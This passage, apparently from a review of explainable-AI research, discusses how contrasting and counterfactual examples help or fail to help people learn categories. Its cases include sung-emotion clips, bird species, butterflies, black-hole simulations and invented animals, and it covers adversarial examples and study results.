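How large a difference must be for people to notice it depends on what has changed. Zhang and Lim asked participants to compare pairs of clips on each of their six cues, and found that people were best at hearing differences in speaking rate and shrillness, and worst at hearing differences in pauses and in how much the pitch varied. A distance measure that adds up changes in these cues would have to account for this, or the clip chosen could differ only in a way most people miss. Dividing each change by the cue's usual spread, as Wachter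 and colleagues suggest, doesn't solve the problem, because a cue can vary a lot between recordings even if people find differences in it hard to hear.

The same kind of contrast can be too fine for one listener but useful to another who knows what to listen for. One of Zhang and Lim's interviewees found the neutral and calm clips too alike. A participant in their controlled experiment, who had listened for a change in inflection or speed, called the clips "helpful to tell the difference between the neutral and calm voice".

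### Changes nobody can hear

The nearest counterfactual to a recording can differ from it by far less than anyone could hear. Kelly and Chockler (2026) studied which parts of a sound determine a classifier's output in *I Guess That's Why They Call it the Blues*. A sound can be described by the strength of each frequency in it, and their music clips contain about 240,000 frequencies. Changing one frequency was enough to flip the genre label 58% of the time.

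That figure is for the most easily flipped of five music classifiers, and the lowest rate was 18%. Rates for three classifiers of sung emotion ranged from 9% to 79%. Even smaller changes, which Kelly and Chockler describe as inaudible, flipped 62% of inputs. They tried these only on clips whose label they had already flipped, so 62% is not the rate for all clips. They report no listening test, but the changes are so slight that people probably couldn't hear them.

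The emotion clips were songs from RAVDESS, the same database that supplied Zhang and Lim's spoken recordings. In one example, a classifier's label changed from "calm" to "sad" after a tiny change in amplitude and a small burst of noise about 1.6 seconds in. A listener would presumably hear the same calm singing in both versions.

This pair is excellent by the formula for the nearest counterfactual. It is also accurate about the classifier, which labels one version calm and the other sad because of something in that tiny change. An engineer could use the pair as a sign that the classifier is relying on something other than what makes a voice sound sad.

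Kelly and Chockler also found that, on average, each of the five music classifiers needed less than 2.3% of a classical recording's frequencies to label it classical. When they overlaid these small sets of frequencies from 99 classical recordings, three of the classifiers still labelled the result classical, although to a human ear it doesn't sound like any particular genre. Kelly and Chockler avoid calling their results "explanations" because the word suggests that a person could interpret them.

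The listener gets much less from the pair than the engineer does. She can't say what changed, so she can't listen for that change in the next clip or predict how the classifier will label the clip. She also can't judge whether the change is a good reason for a different label. She learns only that this clip is close to the boundary between two labels, which she could have learned from one sentence without hearing the pair.

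The pair might even leave her worse off. If a program presents two identical-sounding clips as calm and sad, she may decide that she is bad at hearing sadness, or she may pick out a breath or a click that was there all along and remember it as a sign of sadness. People can also be misled by a small change they do notice if they take it for an important one, as happened with Sixt and colleagues' invented animals.

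### How adversarial examples relate to counterfactuals

Researchers call an input with an adversarial perturbation an adversarial example. Like a useful counterfactual, it results from a small change that flips the classifier's output, but its new label is wrong. The singer still sounds calm after the change, so the label "sad" is a mistake and the example is adversarial. If the search had returned a version in which she did sound sad, it would have been a useful counterfactual.

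Here the predicted label has changed but the true one has not. The classifier outputs "sad" for both the useful version and the useless one, so its output can't be used to tell them apart. A proximity score will usually favour the useless version because it is closer to the original. Checking whether the clip sounds realistic doesn't help much, because an inaudibly altered recording of a real singer still sounds exactly like a real singer. Somebody has to listen to the altered clip and say what emotion they hear, or the designer has to use real recordings whose emotion is already known.

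Kelly and Chockler conclude that whether their altered clips count as adversarial depends on what an attacker can do. Many of the changes are so small that they disappear when the clip is saved as an ordinary WAV file, which rounds the values. A program could therefore find a counterfactual, save it and play the user a clip that the classifier labels "calm" again.

### "Remember the wrong thing"

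People can see a difference clearly and still struggle to use it. In one of four interview tasks, Jin and colleagues asked lay people to imagine preparing for a biology exam with a program that recognises birds. One possible explanation was a card showing two birds that the program assigns to different species. The card highlighted the features that differed and kept the others the same.

One participant liked how the card highlighted the difference and said it would "help me remember the different features", but also said, "I think this tool will make me remember the wrong thing." The participant was already confused, and the card showed similar information. Both comments can be true. A difference such as throat colour is easy to see on the card, but students don't have the card in the exam. A student who remembers the two throat colours but not which species each belongs to could then misidentify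 the bird.

Some participants also could not see how the counterfactual card differed from a picture with the important features highlighted. Such a picture highlights what the prediction relied on, while the card highlights what would have to change for a different prediction. If a bird's beak is important for recognising it but is the same in both species, the picture would highlight the beak and the card would not.

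Jin and colleagues conclude that counterfactual examples may be a poor starting point and should perhaps be shown only on request. Typical examples of each bird species separate the categories more clearly, which one participant thought made them easier to tell apart and remember. A learner could therefore see a typical member of each species first and a close pair later, once she can tell the species apart.

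These are opinions about mock-up cards, which Jin and colleagues drew by hand without a working classifier. They didn't test whether anyone learned the birds. The worry about remembering the wrong thing is plausible, but we can't tell from the interviews how often it happens.

### Near misses

The idea of teaching with a pair of examples that differ in one crucial way is much older than counterfactual explanations. The computer scientist Patrick Winston introduced it in 1970, in work that became his MIT thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples*. He used the term "near miss" for a negative example that closely resembles a positive one. *Extending Analogical Generalization with Near-Misses* (2015) explains that the two should ideally have only one difference, because the learner then knows what an example must have to belong to the category.

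In Winston's best-known case, a program learns what an arch is from toy blocks, where two upright blocks with a third lying across them make an arch. If the teacher pushes the uprights together until they touch, the blocks no longer form an arch, and the program can conclude that the uprights need a gap between them. A pile of blocks isn't an arch either, but it differs from one in so many ways that the program would learn very little from it.

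Winston's system required the teacher to know how the program represented the concept internally, because a near miss only works if the learner can represent the difference. The program's description recorded whether two blocks touched, so a gap of any size was enough. A person looking at real blocks would not notice a gap the width of a hair. An adversarial example fails as a near miss for people for the same reason, since the change affects the classifier but the person who is supposed to learn from it doesn't notice it.

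Close pairs have advantages when people can see the difference. Smith and Gentner (2014), in *The Role of Difference-Detection in Learning Contrastive Categories*, call such pairs "self-aligning" because even children and novices can easily match the parts of one example to the parts of the other. Once people have matched the parts, there are few other differences to distract them. Smith and Gentner cite an experiment in which people looked for an error in a drawing of a skeleton. People found it faster with a correct skeleton in the same position beside it than with a mirror image of that correct skeleton. The mirror image contained the same information but was harder to line up with the drawing.

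Zhang and Lim's recordings were well matched because the same actor spoke the same words, so a listener could compare "door" with "door". Two different sentences would have been harder to compare, even if the emotions differed just as much.

Smith and Gentner also point out that many distinctions can't be shown with near misses, because members of the two categories overlap in some ways and differ in many others. They studied one such distinction, between positive feedback, where a change leads to more change in the same direction, and negative feedback, where the system counteracts the change. Participants compared cases of the two kinds, listed differences and then classified new cases. People who first matched up the parts of the two cases noticed other kinds of differences than people who didn't, and the kinds people noticed predicted how well they classified. This suggests that when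 a close pair isn't available, a designer could help by showing which parts of two less similar examples correspond.

A close pair may also teach only part of what a learner needs. Nokes and Ross (2007), in *Near-Miss versus Surface-Different Comparisons in Analogical Learning and Generalization*, taught 30 people four principles of probability. Each participant practised two principles on problems that told the same story as the worked example but swapped the objects' roles, and the other two on problems that told a different story. The weaker half of the learners were better at putting numbers into the right places in a formula after same-story practice than after different-story practice (90% against 79%), but worse at choosing which formula a new problem needed (46% against 58%).

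These differences could easily be chance, because each half had only about 15 people and the split was made after the results were in. Still, the pattern makes sense. A close pair shows what one difference does, but not where else it applies, as more varied examples would. For example, someone who has heard one actor's voice go from sad to happy may not recognise the same change in a stranger's voice.

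### Which pairs are worth comparing

Rubi Hammer and colleagues calculated how much information a learner can gain from comparing two examples. The creatures in *Feature saliency and feedback information interactively impact visual category learning* differ in body width, limbs and horns, and only one of these features decides which category a creature belongs to. Before seeing any pair, the learner has three possible rules. If a pair leaves $k$ of them possible, it provides $\log_2(3/k)$ bits of information.

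Suppose two creatures from different categories differ only in width. Width must be the rule, so $k = 1$ and the pair provides 1.585 bits. If they differ in width and limbs, either could be the rule, and the pair provides 0.585 bits. If they differ in all three features, the learner knows no more than before. When two creatures come from the same category, the rule must be a feature they share, so a pair with more differences is more informative. The most informative pair has the same width and differs in everything else.

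Good contrasting pairs are uncommon. If creatures have three features with two forms each, and width determines the category, there are eight possible creatures and 16 pairs from different categories. Only four of those pairs differ in width alone, and another four provide no information. Each of the 12 pairs from the same category rules out at least one feature. A method for finding counterfactuals can be seen as a way to pick out the four pairs that differ only in width, which a learner who sees random examples will rarely encounter.

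The advantage of same-category pairs grows when several features matter. A pair from the same category shows that none of its differences matters, while a pair from different categories shows only that at least one does. In *Comparison processes in category learning*, Hammer and colleagues (2008) conclude that comparing members of the same category is far more informative in most everyday situations. They also found that people tend to prefer one way of comparing over the other, so they often fail to use the information a pair contains.

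An experiment in *The development of category learning strategies* (2009) compared how well people learn from two sets of pairs chosen to provide the same amount of information. Participants studied pairs of unfamiliar objects in which two features determined the category and two were irrelevant. Some saw only same-category pairs, and others saw only different-category pairs. Children aged 6 to 9 learned from same-category pairs as well as adults did, but failed to learn from different-category pairs. Older children and adults learned from both.

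Using contrast therefore seems to be a skill people learn later. Adults have it but may not use it first. This could partly explain why some of Zhang and Lim's listeners looked for the recording that matched the clip, although the explanation was meant to show them a difference.

All these calculations assume that the learner can see the features. *Feature saliency and feedback information interactively impact visual category learning* used one set of creatures whose features were easy to see and another whose features were hard to see. If a learner can't see that one creature is slightly wider, the pair looks like two identical creatures with different labels, and she gets none of the pair's 1.585 bits of information.

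Similar classes can still be worth contrasting. According to the review of earlier experiments in *Adaptively triggered comparisons enhance perceptual category learning*, a study of face learning, comparing categories helps most when they are very similar and the distinguishing features are hard to find. When the categories look very different, comparing them may not help at all, presumably because people can already tell them apart. By this account, a contrasting pair is more useful for neutral and calm than for happy and sad, provided that the listener can hear the difference once she knows about it.

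### Naming the difference

The simplest way to help someone find a faint difference is to say what it is. Zhang and Lim's cue list named the differences, and participants who had it along with the clips did better than those with no explanation. Williams and Roop (2025), in *Instruction consisting of a rule and set of examples and nonexamples*, tested a more complete form of this approach with abstract figures based on a triangle. Each figure had 12 features, three of them essential, such as a smaller triangle inside the large one.

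Participants watched a video that stated the rule, then showed two figures that belonged to the concept but differed in every inessential feature. It then showed near misses, each lacking exactly one essential feature. In Hammer's terms, these are the most informative pairs of both kinds, because the two figures in the same category differ as much as possible and each near miss is as close as possible to a figure that belongs.

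In the tests, participants had to pick the one correct figure out of four, including figures they had never seen. They learned the concept reliably and quickly from the instruction. They never learned it within a session by picking figures and being told whether they were right, even though the wrong options were near misses. So seeing many close contrasts and getting feedback was not enough for people to work out the difference.

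The first of the two experiments had only four participants, and Williams and Roop didn't test the rule and the examples separately, so the rule may have produced most of the effect. The essential features were also easy to see and describe, but a classifier's reasons often aren't. For example, a listener who is correctly told that one frequency in an adversarial clip is slightly weaker still can't hear the change.

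Words can also be too vague to identify a difference. Some of Jin and colleagues' participants valued written rules for listing things that a person might overlook in a picture, but another complained that a rule was broad enough to fit many other birds.

### Highlighting the difference

Experiments on learning to classify rocks suggest that the placement of a description affects how much it helps. In *Feature highlighting enhances learning of a complex natural-science category* (2019), captions describing a rock's features didn't improve learning compared with showing only the picture and the category name. When the same descriptions were linked to the relevant parts of the picture, people became better at classifying new rocks and were still better two days later. Without these links, a learner who reads that a rock has a certain texture may not know which part of the picture to look at.

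*Effects of Feature Highlighting and Causal Explanations on Category Learning* (2022) found that highlighting features helped consistently when the categories were easy to confuse and the features reliably distinguished them, but not in every case. Explaining what had caused the features made no further difference. Adversarial pairs again fail the reliability condition, because a tiny change that flips the classifier's label for one clip is unlikely to distinguish calm singing from sad singing in general.

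The rock experiments may also help explain why the saliency bar in Zhang and Lim's voice study was disappointing. The bar showed where to listen and a separate display listed the cues to listen for, but nothing connected the two. Zhang and Lim suggest labeling highlighted moments with specific cues, such as "higher pitch" at the last word, but they haven't tested this. It would suit a rising tone at the end of a sentence better than overall loudness, which has no particular location.

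### Exaggerating the difference

A designer could also make the difference larger than the classifier requires. If 4 extra decibels are enough to change the label from "sad" to "happy", a clip with 10 extra decibels would make the role of loudness more obvious. But it would no longer show the loudness at which the label changes, and a listener might conclude that the change requires 10 extra decibels. Playing both clips in order would reduce that risk.

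There is little direct evidence that exaggerating a counterfactual helps people understand a classifier. Williams and Roop mention earlier research on starting practice with examples that differ more, to help people learn to tell them apart. That research supports showing beginners easy contrasts first, but it is about the order in which people see examples, not whether exaggerating them helps.

Exaggeration also helps only if the original change was meaningful. Strengthening a single frequency in a recording of calm singing would eventually add an audible whistle without making the singer sound sadder. Even a meaningful change can be exaggerated too much. When *SEER* strengthened the emotion in happy clips, more listeners mistook them for angry ones.

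## Telling apart birds, butterflies and black holes

A beginner can see a crested auklet and a red-faced cormorant clearly without knowing which of their differences matter. The auklet's crown, neck and coloured beak all help a classifier recognise it, but the cormorant looks similar in many of these places. In an example from Goyal and colleagues, the beak distinguishes the two birds. A different beak is easy to see once someone points to it, unlike an inaudible change to a recording, so bird photographs are a good way to test whether pointing helps.

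### Swapping regions between two photographs

Goyal and colleagues start with two photographs, one that the classifier assigns to the fact and one that it assigns to the foil. The classifier works in two stages. The first divides a photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 cells and describes each cell with 512 numbers. The second turns this grid into a probability for each of 200 species. To test a swap, the program copies the numbers for one cell of the foil bird into the grid of the original bird, then runs the second stage again. In symbols, the altered grid is

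$$f(I^{*}) = (1 - a) \circ f(I) + a \circ P f(I')$$

Here $f(I)$ and $f(I')$ are the grids of the original and the foil photograph. The list $a$ has an entry for each of the 49 cells, which is 1 if the cell is replaced and 0 if it is kept, and $\circ$ multiplies cell by cell. $P$ rearranges the foil photograph's cells, because two birds rarely sit in the same part of the picture.

Checking every combination to find the one with the fewest swaps would take too long, so the program tries all 49 × 49 = 2,401 single swaps, keeps the one that raises the foil's probability most, and repeats until the output changes. The output changed after an average of 7.4 swaps when the foil was a random species and 5.3 when it was a species with similar features.

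The viewer sees the two photographs with a box around each matched region. Every replacement comes from a photograph of a real bird, so the program can't use the kind of faint noise that makes an adversarial example. It can still choose an unhelpful match, and in one case it replaced a bird's head with another bird's long legs. The chosen regions were on the bird rather than the background 97% of the time, but the two matched regions showed the same body part only 20% of the time.

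### The first teaching test

In Goyal and colleagues' teaching test, people got feedback after their mistakes in practice. Those who saw the matched regions went on to get 78.77% of the test birds right, compared with 74.29% for those who saw a saliency map and 71.09% for those who learned only that their answer was wrong.

Each session had only five test birds. For every five sessions, or 25 birds, people shown the matched regions got about two more birds right than people given no explanation, and about one more than people shown the saliency map.

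The participants were 26 graduate students in machine learning, who completed an average of 6.2 sessions each and spent just under four minutes on each session. They gave about 800 test answers across the three conditions, but answers from the same student or about the same pair of species are likely to be similar. Goyal and colleagues found that the advantage of matched regions over no explanation was significant only at the 87% confidence level, and over saliency maps only at 51%. Researchers usually require 95%. If matched regions and saliency maps taught students equally well, a gap at least this large between them would occur about half the time.

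Machine learning students may also find these displays easier to read than other people do, so Goyal and colleagues ran an extra study with nine people who knew nothing about machine learning. These participants got 72.4% right with the matched regions and 61.7% without an explanation. The improvement is slightly larger than in the main study, but nine people are too few for a firm conclusion.

Some of the improvement over no explanation could also come from studying an extra picture. The feedback with matched regions included a photograph of the other species in a similar pose, which people who were only told that they were wrong did not see. The feedback also appeared only after mistakes, so a learner who guessed well during practice saw few explanations.

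### Covering the rest of the bird

*SCOUT* darkened everything outside the matched regions and told learners to ignore the dark parts, because a box around a beak would still let them look at the wings.

*SCOUT* also finds the regions without trying thousands of swaps. It multiplies three saliency maps:

$$d = a_{\text{fact}} \cdot (\max a_{\text{foil}} - a_{\text{foil}}) \cdot a_{\text{conf}}$$

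The first factor is large where the picture supports the predicted species, and the second is large where it does not support the foil. Together they work much like the formula behind Zhang and Lim's saliency bar for voices. The third factor is large where the classifier is confident, and it matters most for similar birds, whose ordinary saliency maps both tend to cover most of the body.

Suppose the throat has a value of 0.8 for the predicted species, 0.2 for the foil and 0.9 for confidence, while the wing has 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5. If the foil's highest value anywhere is 1, the throat scores 0.8 × (1 − 0.2) × 0.9 = 0.58 and the wing scores 0.8 × (1 − 0.7) × 0.5 = 0.12. The program highlights the throat, then repeats the calculation on a photograph of the foil species with the two classes reversed. For a Laysan albatross and a sooty albatross, it highlights the throat and bill, which are white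 and yellow in the Laysan but black in the sooty.

The teaching test used two species, the hooded warbler and the Kentucky warbler. The experimenters chose them because birds within each species vary a lot and colour alone doesn't separate the two. Before training, every learner answered "Don't know" to all the pictures. After studying ten pairs, learners who saw the highlighted regions got 95% of the test questions right. Learners who saw the whole pictures got 77%, and learners who saw randomly chosen regions, without knowing that they were random, got 60%.

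The whole pictures included the highlighted regions, so the 18-point gap suggests that people benefited from having less to look at. The gap between 95% and 60% is less informative, because random highlighting often hides the feature a learner needs. Alongside these scores, *SCOUT* doesn't report how many learners there were or how much the scores varied. A single pair of species also can't show how well the method works in general, since these two warblers may happen to differ in a region that the program finds easily.

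### Matching a head with a head

Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, tested 155 pairs of classes. They noticed that both earlier methods often matched different body parts, such as one bird's wing with another bird's head. A learner gets little from that comparison, because wings look different from heads in every species. Comparing two wings or two heads shows the features that distinguish the species.

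Their program uses the same search as Goyal and colleagues' but adds a second image model, which estimates how likely two cells are to show the same part. The bird classifier itself was poor at this job, because it had learned to tell different kinds of beak apart instead of grouping them as beaks. A model trained without any class labels did better. The program picks the swap with the highest value of

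$$\log g + \lambda \log m$$

where $g$ is the probability of the foil after the swap, $m$ is the estimated chance that the cells match, and $\lambda$ sets how much matching counts. Vandenhende and colleagues chose a $\lambda$ of 0.4, which amounts to ranking swaps by $g \times m^{0.4}$. Suppose that replacing a head with legs raises the foil's probability to 0.6 but has a match of only 0.01, while replacing the head with another head gives 0.4 and 0.2. The first swap scores 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.10 and the second scores 0.4 × 0.53 = 0.21, so the program chooses the second, even though the first has a stronger effect on the classifier.

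The program can also search several photographs of the foil species, which helps when the bird in one of them has its head turned away. With both changes, the share of swaps that matched the same labelled body part rose from 8.3% to 35.3% for one classifier, and the number of swaps needed fell from 5.5 to 3.9. The 35.3% is probably too low, because a wing can cover several cells while its label sits in only one.

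For the teaching test, Vandenhende and colleagues hired 25 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers studied ten pairs of photographs for each pair of species, with everything outside one matched region blurred, then classified ten test images. The researchers called the species "class A" and "class B" because a name such as "red-headed woodpecker" would reveal the answer. Every method used the same classifier and photographs, with only one photograph of the foil species at a time.

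| How the program chose the regions | Random photographs | Photographs selected for better part-matching |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps without a matching rule | 76.7% | 64.3% |
| Combined saliency maps | 77.4% | 62.8% |
| Swaps that favour the same part | 80.5% | 82.1% |

With random photographs, learners did three or four points better when the regions tended to show the same part. Vandenhende and colleagues report no significance test for this difference, so it could be due to chance. For the other column, they picked photographs on which their own method matched parts better than the other two did. The comparison between methods is therefore unfair, but it is still a useful test of matching. Scores for the other two methods fell by more than 12 points, while the score for the new method barely rose. Poor matching seems to hurt learners more than good matching helps them.

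Blurring probably makes the harm worse. If a learner sees one bird's wing and another bird's head, with everything else blurred, she can't compare their wings, whereas in normal photographs she could ignore the boxes and look for herself. None of these workers studied whole photographs, so we can't tell from the experiment whether even the best regions were better than no explanation.

In the same experiment, learners shown *SCOUT*'s regions reached 77.4% accuracy across the 155 pairs, compared with 95% on the pair of warblers in *SCOUT*'s original experiment. The learners, the size of the regions and the display all differed, so this isn't an exact repetition. Still, the gap suggests that the 95% depended heavily on the choice of species or on details of the original experiment.

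A matched region can still leave a learner unsure what to look at. If two birds' heads differ in both beak colour and forehead colour, the region contains both. Vandenhende and colleagues added a program that names the attribute that mattered most to the classifier. The named attribute distinguished the two species 74.5% of the time with their regions, compared with 67.0% with Goyal and colleagues' regions and 46.7% with *SCOUT*'s. They did not test the names on learners, who would have received a misleading name about a quarter of the time.

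### Changing one picture into the other class

Photographs of two bird species also differ in pose, lighting and background. In *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion*, Chiquier, Avrech and colleagues (2025) avoid these extra differences by making a new version of the same picture. They worked with six kinds of image and tested two on learners. One was photographs of monarch and viceroy butterflies, which people often confuse. The other was images from two kinds of black hole simulation, MAD and SANE, which make different assumptions about the magnetised gas around the black hole. Chiquier and colleagues say astronomers had no established description of how MAD and SANE images differ.

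The method starts with an embedding, a list of numbers that an image model uses to summarise a picture. DIFFusion averages the embeddings of each class and subtracts one average from the other. It then adds the difference to the embedding $c$ of the picture it is changing:

$$\hat{c} = c + \omega\,(\bar{c}_{\text{foil}} - \bar{c}_{\text{fact}})$$

where $\omega$ sets the size of the shift. Suppose that embeddings had only two numbers, that monarchs averaged (2, 7) and that viceroys averaged (5, 6). The difference would be (3, −1), so with $\omega = 1$ a monarch at (1, 8) would move to (4, 7). It would differ from the average viceroy exactly as it had differed from the average monarch, by (−1, 1). The aim is to change the species while keeping what is particular to this butterfly.

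DIFFusion then turns the shifted embedding into a picture using a diffusion model, which makes images by starting with random noise and removing it in steps, guided by an embedding. DIFFusion first finds the noise from which the model would recreate the original picture, then runs the model on that noise with the shifted embedding. The noise preserves the layout of the original, while the embedding adds the features of the other class. Skipping more of the early steps keeps the result closer to the original.

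To find a small but sufficient change, Chiquier and colleagues generated ten versions of each picture. Starting with the version closest to the original, they kept the first that changed the output of a separate group of classifiers. This resembles the search for a nearest counterfactual, but the classifiers determine only how large the change is, while its direction comes from the real labels of the images. A learner therefore studies how monarchs differ from viceroys more than how any particular classifier tells them apart.

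The image generator also has to be good enough to change the classifiers' output. Before Chiquier and colleagues gave it extra training on butterflies, only 31% of its altered butterfly images did so, about as low a rate as that of the voice generator Zhang and Lim rejected. After the extra training, all of its altered butterfly images changed the output.

### Watching the difference appear

Chiquier and colleagues showed learners a video of the original picture changing into the altered one. When two pictures sit side by side, a viewer has to remember one while looking at the other and can easily miss a small difference. In a video of a single butterfly, everything the two versions share stays still, so a black line appearing across the wing is hard to miss.

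The videos showed learners several differences that nobody described to them in words. The viceroy has a line across its wing that the monarch lacks, and a smaller head with fewer dots. SANE black holes have more uniform wisps of light, while MAD black holes have a more prominent photon ring, the thin bright ring around the dark centre.

In the teaching test, Chiquier and colleagues divided student volunteers into three groups of ten. One group studied a folder of labelled but unpaired images for three minutes. The other two groups studied the folder for one minute and watched videos for two, one minute for each direction of change. One of these groups saw DIFFusion's videos, and the other saw videos from the best rival method, which learns a text-like code for each class and uses it to edit the image. Everyone then labelled 50 images, half from each class. The table gives each group's average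 score, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Study material | Black holes | Butterflies |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired images only | 78.6% (13.7) | 61.6% (22.8) |
| Images and the rival method's videos | 77.2% (11.5) | 62.8% (16.8) |
| Images and DIFFusion's videos | 90.8% (4.8) | 87.8% (10.4) |

The result was most striking for butterflies, where people who studied only real photographs did little better than guessing on average, while nine of the ten who saw DIFFusion's videos scored above 80%. The video group's scores were also closer together, which suggests that the videos most helped people who would otherwise have missed the difference between the butterflies.

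The group that watched the rival method's videos serves as a control. Its members also saw butterflies and black holes change class, for the same amount of time, but learned no more than people who had only the folder. DIFFusion's advantage must therefore have something to do with which features changed, not the novelty of a video.

Closeness to the original pictures doesn't explain DIFFusion's advantage either. Learners did better with its altered pictures for both black holes and butterflies, but only its butterflies were closer to the originals than the rival's. On a standard measure of how different two pictures look, DIFFusion's black holes averaged 0.076 and the rival's 0.045, while for butterflies the averages were 0.218 and 0.289. Half of the rival's black hole edits failed to change the classifiers' output. Learners saw only the successful ones, but some of those may have changed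 too little for anyone to notice.

Each group had only ten people, so if one person had scored 100% instead of 50%, the group's average would have risen by five points. The improvement over unpaired images was significant for both black holes (p = .016) and butterflies (p = .004), so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But the size of the improvement is uncertain. The averages and standard deviations in the table give a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 22 points for black holes and about 10 to 43 points for butterflies.

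The experiment also leaves out two comparisons. No group saw DIFFusion's original and altered pictures side by side, so the benefit could come from the pictures themselves rather than from how they were displayed. No group got a written description either. For butterflies, five seconds spent reading "the viceroy has a black line across its wing" might teach as much as two minutes of the videos. The case for video is stronger for black holes, because nobody could already describe the differences in words.

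A transition can go past the point where the class changes. Chiquier and colleagues varied $\omega$ from −0.5 to 1.5 for a scan of a healthy retina. Larger values added the bumps that come with drusen, which are deposits under the retina, and negative values made the retina smoother than it really was. A teacher could use this to exaggerate a feature at first and then make it subtler, though Chiquier and colleagues did not test that on learners.

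Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2025), in *L-WISE*, used an image model to choose training pictures that people should find easy and to alter them so that their class was easier to recognise. As training went on, the pictures became harder and the alterations weaker. Learners became more accurate on unaltered pictures and finished training sooner. This is some of the better evidence that exaggeration can help beginners, though it comes from single pictures and not from counterfactuals.

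Larger teaching studies are expensive, and researchers have begun to ask whether AI models could replace the learners. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) used 14 models to repeat an experiment on estimating blood alcohol, in which people had scored 63.6% after counterfactual explanations, 61.4% after causal ones and 59.0% in a control group. Eight of the models ranked the three conditions in the same order as people had. But the task involved no pictures, and a model may detect a faint change in a butterfly's wing that a person would miss.

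### When the background changes instead

The difference between two class averages includes everything that tends to differ between the two sets of pictures, including things unrelated to the class. Chiquier and colleagues encountered this with two grasses, squirreltail, which grows in dry places, and Canada wild rye, which grows in humid ones. When DIFFusion turned squirreltail into Canada wild rye, it changed the scenery more than the plant.

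A learner who watched those videos might conclude that squirreltail is the grass with the dry background. One of Jin and colleagues' participants had worried about this kind of mistake, remembering the wrong thing, when looking at bird cards. An ordinary teaching test might not reveal it, because if the test photographs come from the same collection, the background will usually indicate the right species and the learner will score well. She would fail only when she saw the grass against a different background, such as a garden or a plain sheet of paper.

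The butterfly photographs, like the grass photographs, came from the public collection iNaturalist. The changes that Chiquier and colleagues describe are on the butterflies' wings and heads, so learners probably studied the insects, but the test doesn't rule out that the backgrounds helped too. The black hole images have no scenery, although they could share some other quirk of the simulations.

DIFFusion doesn't always make this mistake. In another collection, where dogs appear against jungle or desert backgrounds, it turned dachshunds into corgis mainly by changing the dogs. Chiquier and colleagues think this is because the two breeds look quite different and stand out from their surroundings, whereas grasses blend in. This is a problem for teaching, because people need the most help with classes that look alike, and for those classes the method is most likely to change mainly the background.

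A change in the scenery would be useful to somebody checking a collection of photographs for bias. Before anyone uses the same video for teaching, an expert should watch it and confirm that the right thing changes.

### Judging a label instead of learning a species

Learners in these tests eventually had to do the task without the explanation. In everyday use, a person may instead see a program's answer and its explanation together and only need to decide whether to accept the answer. Examples that look most like the input are the most likely to mislead her.

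In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) showed people photographs of birds, each with a classifier's label, and asked whether the label was correct. About half the labels were wrong. Each condition had about 60 online participants, who each judged 30 photographs. People who saw no explanation rejected 41.22% of the wrong labels, while people who saw up to five similar photographs of the predicted species rejected 33.22%.

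A classifier tends to mistake a bird for another species when the bird looks like that species, so the most similar photographs of the wrong species will look like good evidence for the classifier's answer. These photographs show only similarities, without a contrasting example.

Marking the matching parts of the photographs made people more likely to reject a label. With five pairs of matching patches marked, they rejected 53.45% of the wrong labels, but they also accepted slightly fewer of the correct ones than people who saw no explanation (85.99% against 89.87%). Overall, they judged 69.72% of labels correctly, compared with 65.72% for people who saw the same kind of explanation with the marks hidden. The marks made no significant difference in a second experiment with animals and everyday objects such as toasters, perhaps because people already know what to look for in them.

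Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) added contrast in *PCNN*. Their explanation, called probable-class nearest neighbours, also has five photographs, but with one from each of the five species that the classifier ranks as most likely. Someone judging whether a bird is a Caspian tern can then see that several other terns look almost the same. The foils here are real photographs, and the person sees four at once, so the method doesn't depend on predicting which alternative she has in mind.

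Nguyen and colleagues tested this with 27 lay people and compared them with 33 people who saw five photographs of the predicted species. Each person judged 30 labels.

| | Five photographs of the predicted species | One photograph of each of five species |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels rejected | 22.28% | 49.31% |
| Correct labels accepted | 90.99% | 79.78% |
| All labels judged correctly | 54.55% | 64.58% |

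The ten-point gap in overall accuracy is slightly inflated because the group with one species happened to get more wrong labels, which were harder to judge. With equal numbers of right and wrong labels, the scores would be 56.6% and 64.5%, a gap of about eight points.

People caught more errors partly because they were more suspicious. Those who saw five species rejected 35% of all labels, compared with 15% in the other group. But rejecting 35% of labels at random would catch only 35% of the errors, and these people caught 49%. The other group caught 22%. People who saw the contrasting species were therefore also better at telling right labels from wrong ones.

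Whether this is useful depends on how often the classifier is wrong. Nguyen and colleagues made half the test labels wrong, but their classifier is right 88.59% of the time. If people judged right and wrong labels as accurately as they did in the test, then at that rate they would judge 0.8859 × 79.78% + 0.1141 × 49.31% = 76.3% of labels correctly with the contrasting species, and 83.1% with only the predicted species. Someone who accepted every label would be right 88.59% of the time.

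By the same arithmetic, if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the contrasting photographs improve overall accuracy only when the classifier is wrong more than about 29% of the time. At the classifier's actual error rate, the photographs lead people to reject about 3.2 correct labels for each extra error they catch. That trade might be acceptable to someone sorting poisonous mushrooms from edible ones, but probably not to a birdwatcher.

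## Invented animals: finding a classifier's known biases

The bird tests measured whether people learned a species or judged a label correctly. Testing whether people understand what a classifier relies on is harder, because the experimenter has to know what it relies on, and usually doesn't when the classifier is trained on photographs. Sixt and colleagues solved this by inventing two animals. They chose which attributes would go with which animal, trained a classifier on the pictures, and measured how much each attribute affected its output. Then they asked people which attributes the classifier used and scored their answers.

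The study also examined whether explanations work better than looking at what a classifier does. The study's example is Twitter's image-cropping program, which favoured white people over people of colour. Ordinary users discovered this by looking at cropped pictures, without any explanation technique.

### Peeky and Stretchy

The animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each have a spine of four blocks and two pairs of legs. One pair looks the same in both animals. The other pair sits closer to the middle of the body on a Peeky than on a Stretchy. On a scale from 0 (in) to 1 (out), the position of this pair goes up to 0.52 for Peekies and starts at 0.48 for Stretchies. Between those values the two animals are equally likely, so the legs don't help tell them apart and the classifier benefits from using something else.

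Colour helps in this narrow range, where Stretchies are more often red and Peekies more often blue. Animals with clearer legs can be any colour. Peekies with clear legs mostly have cubic blocks and Stretchies with clear legs mostly have round ones, but block shape is random in the ambiguous range, so it adds nothing to what the legs already show. The background also varies from red to blue, but neither it nor posture is related to the kind of animal.

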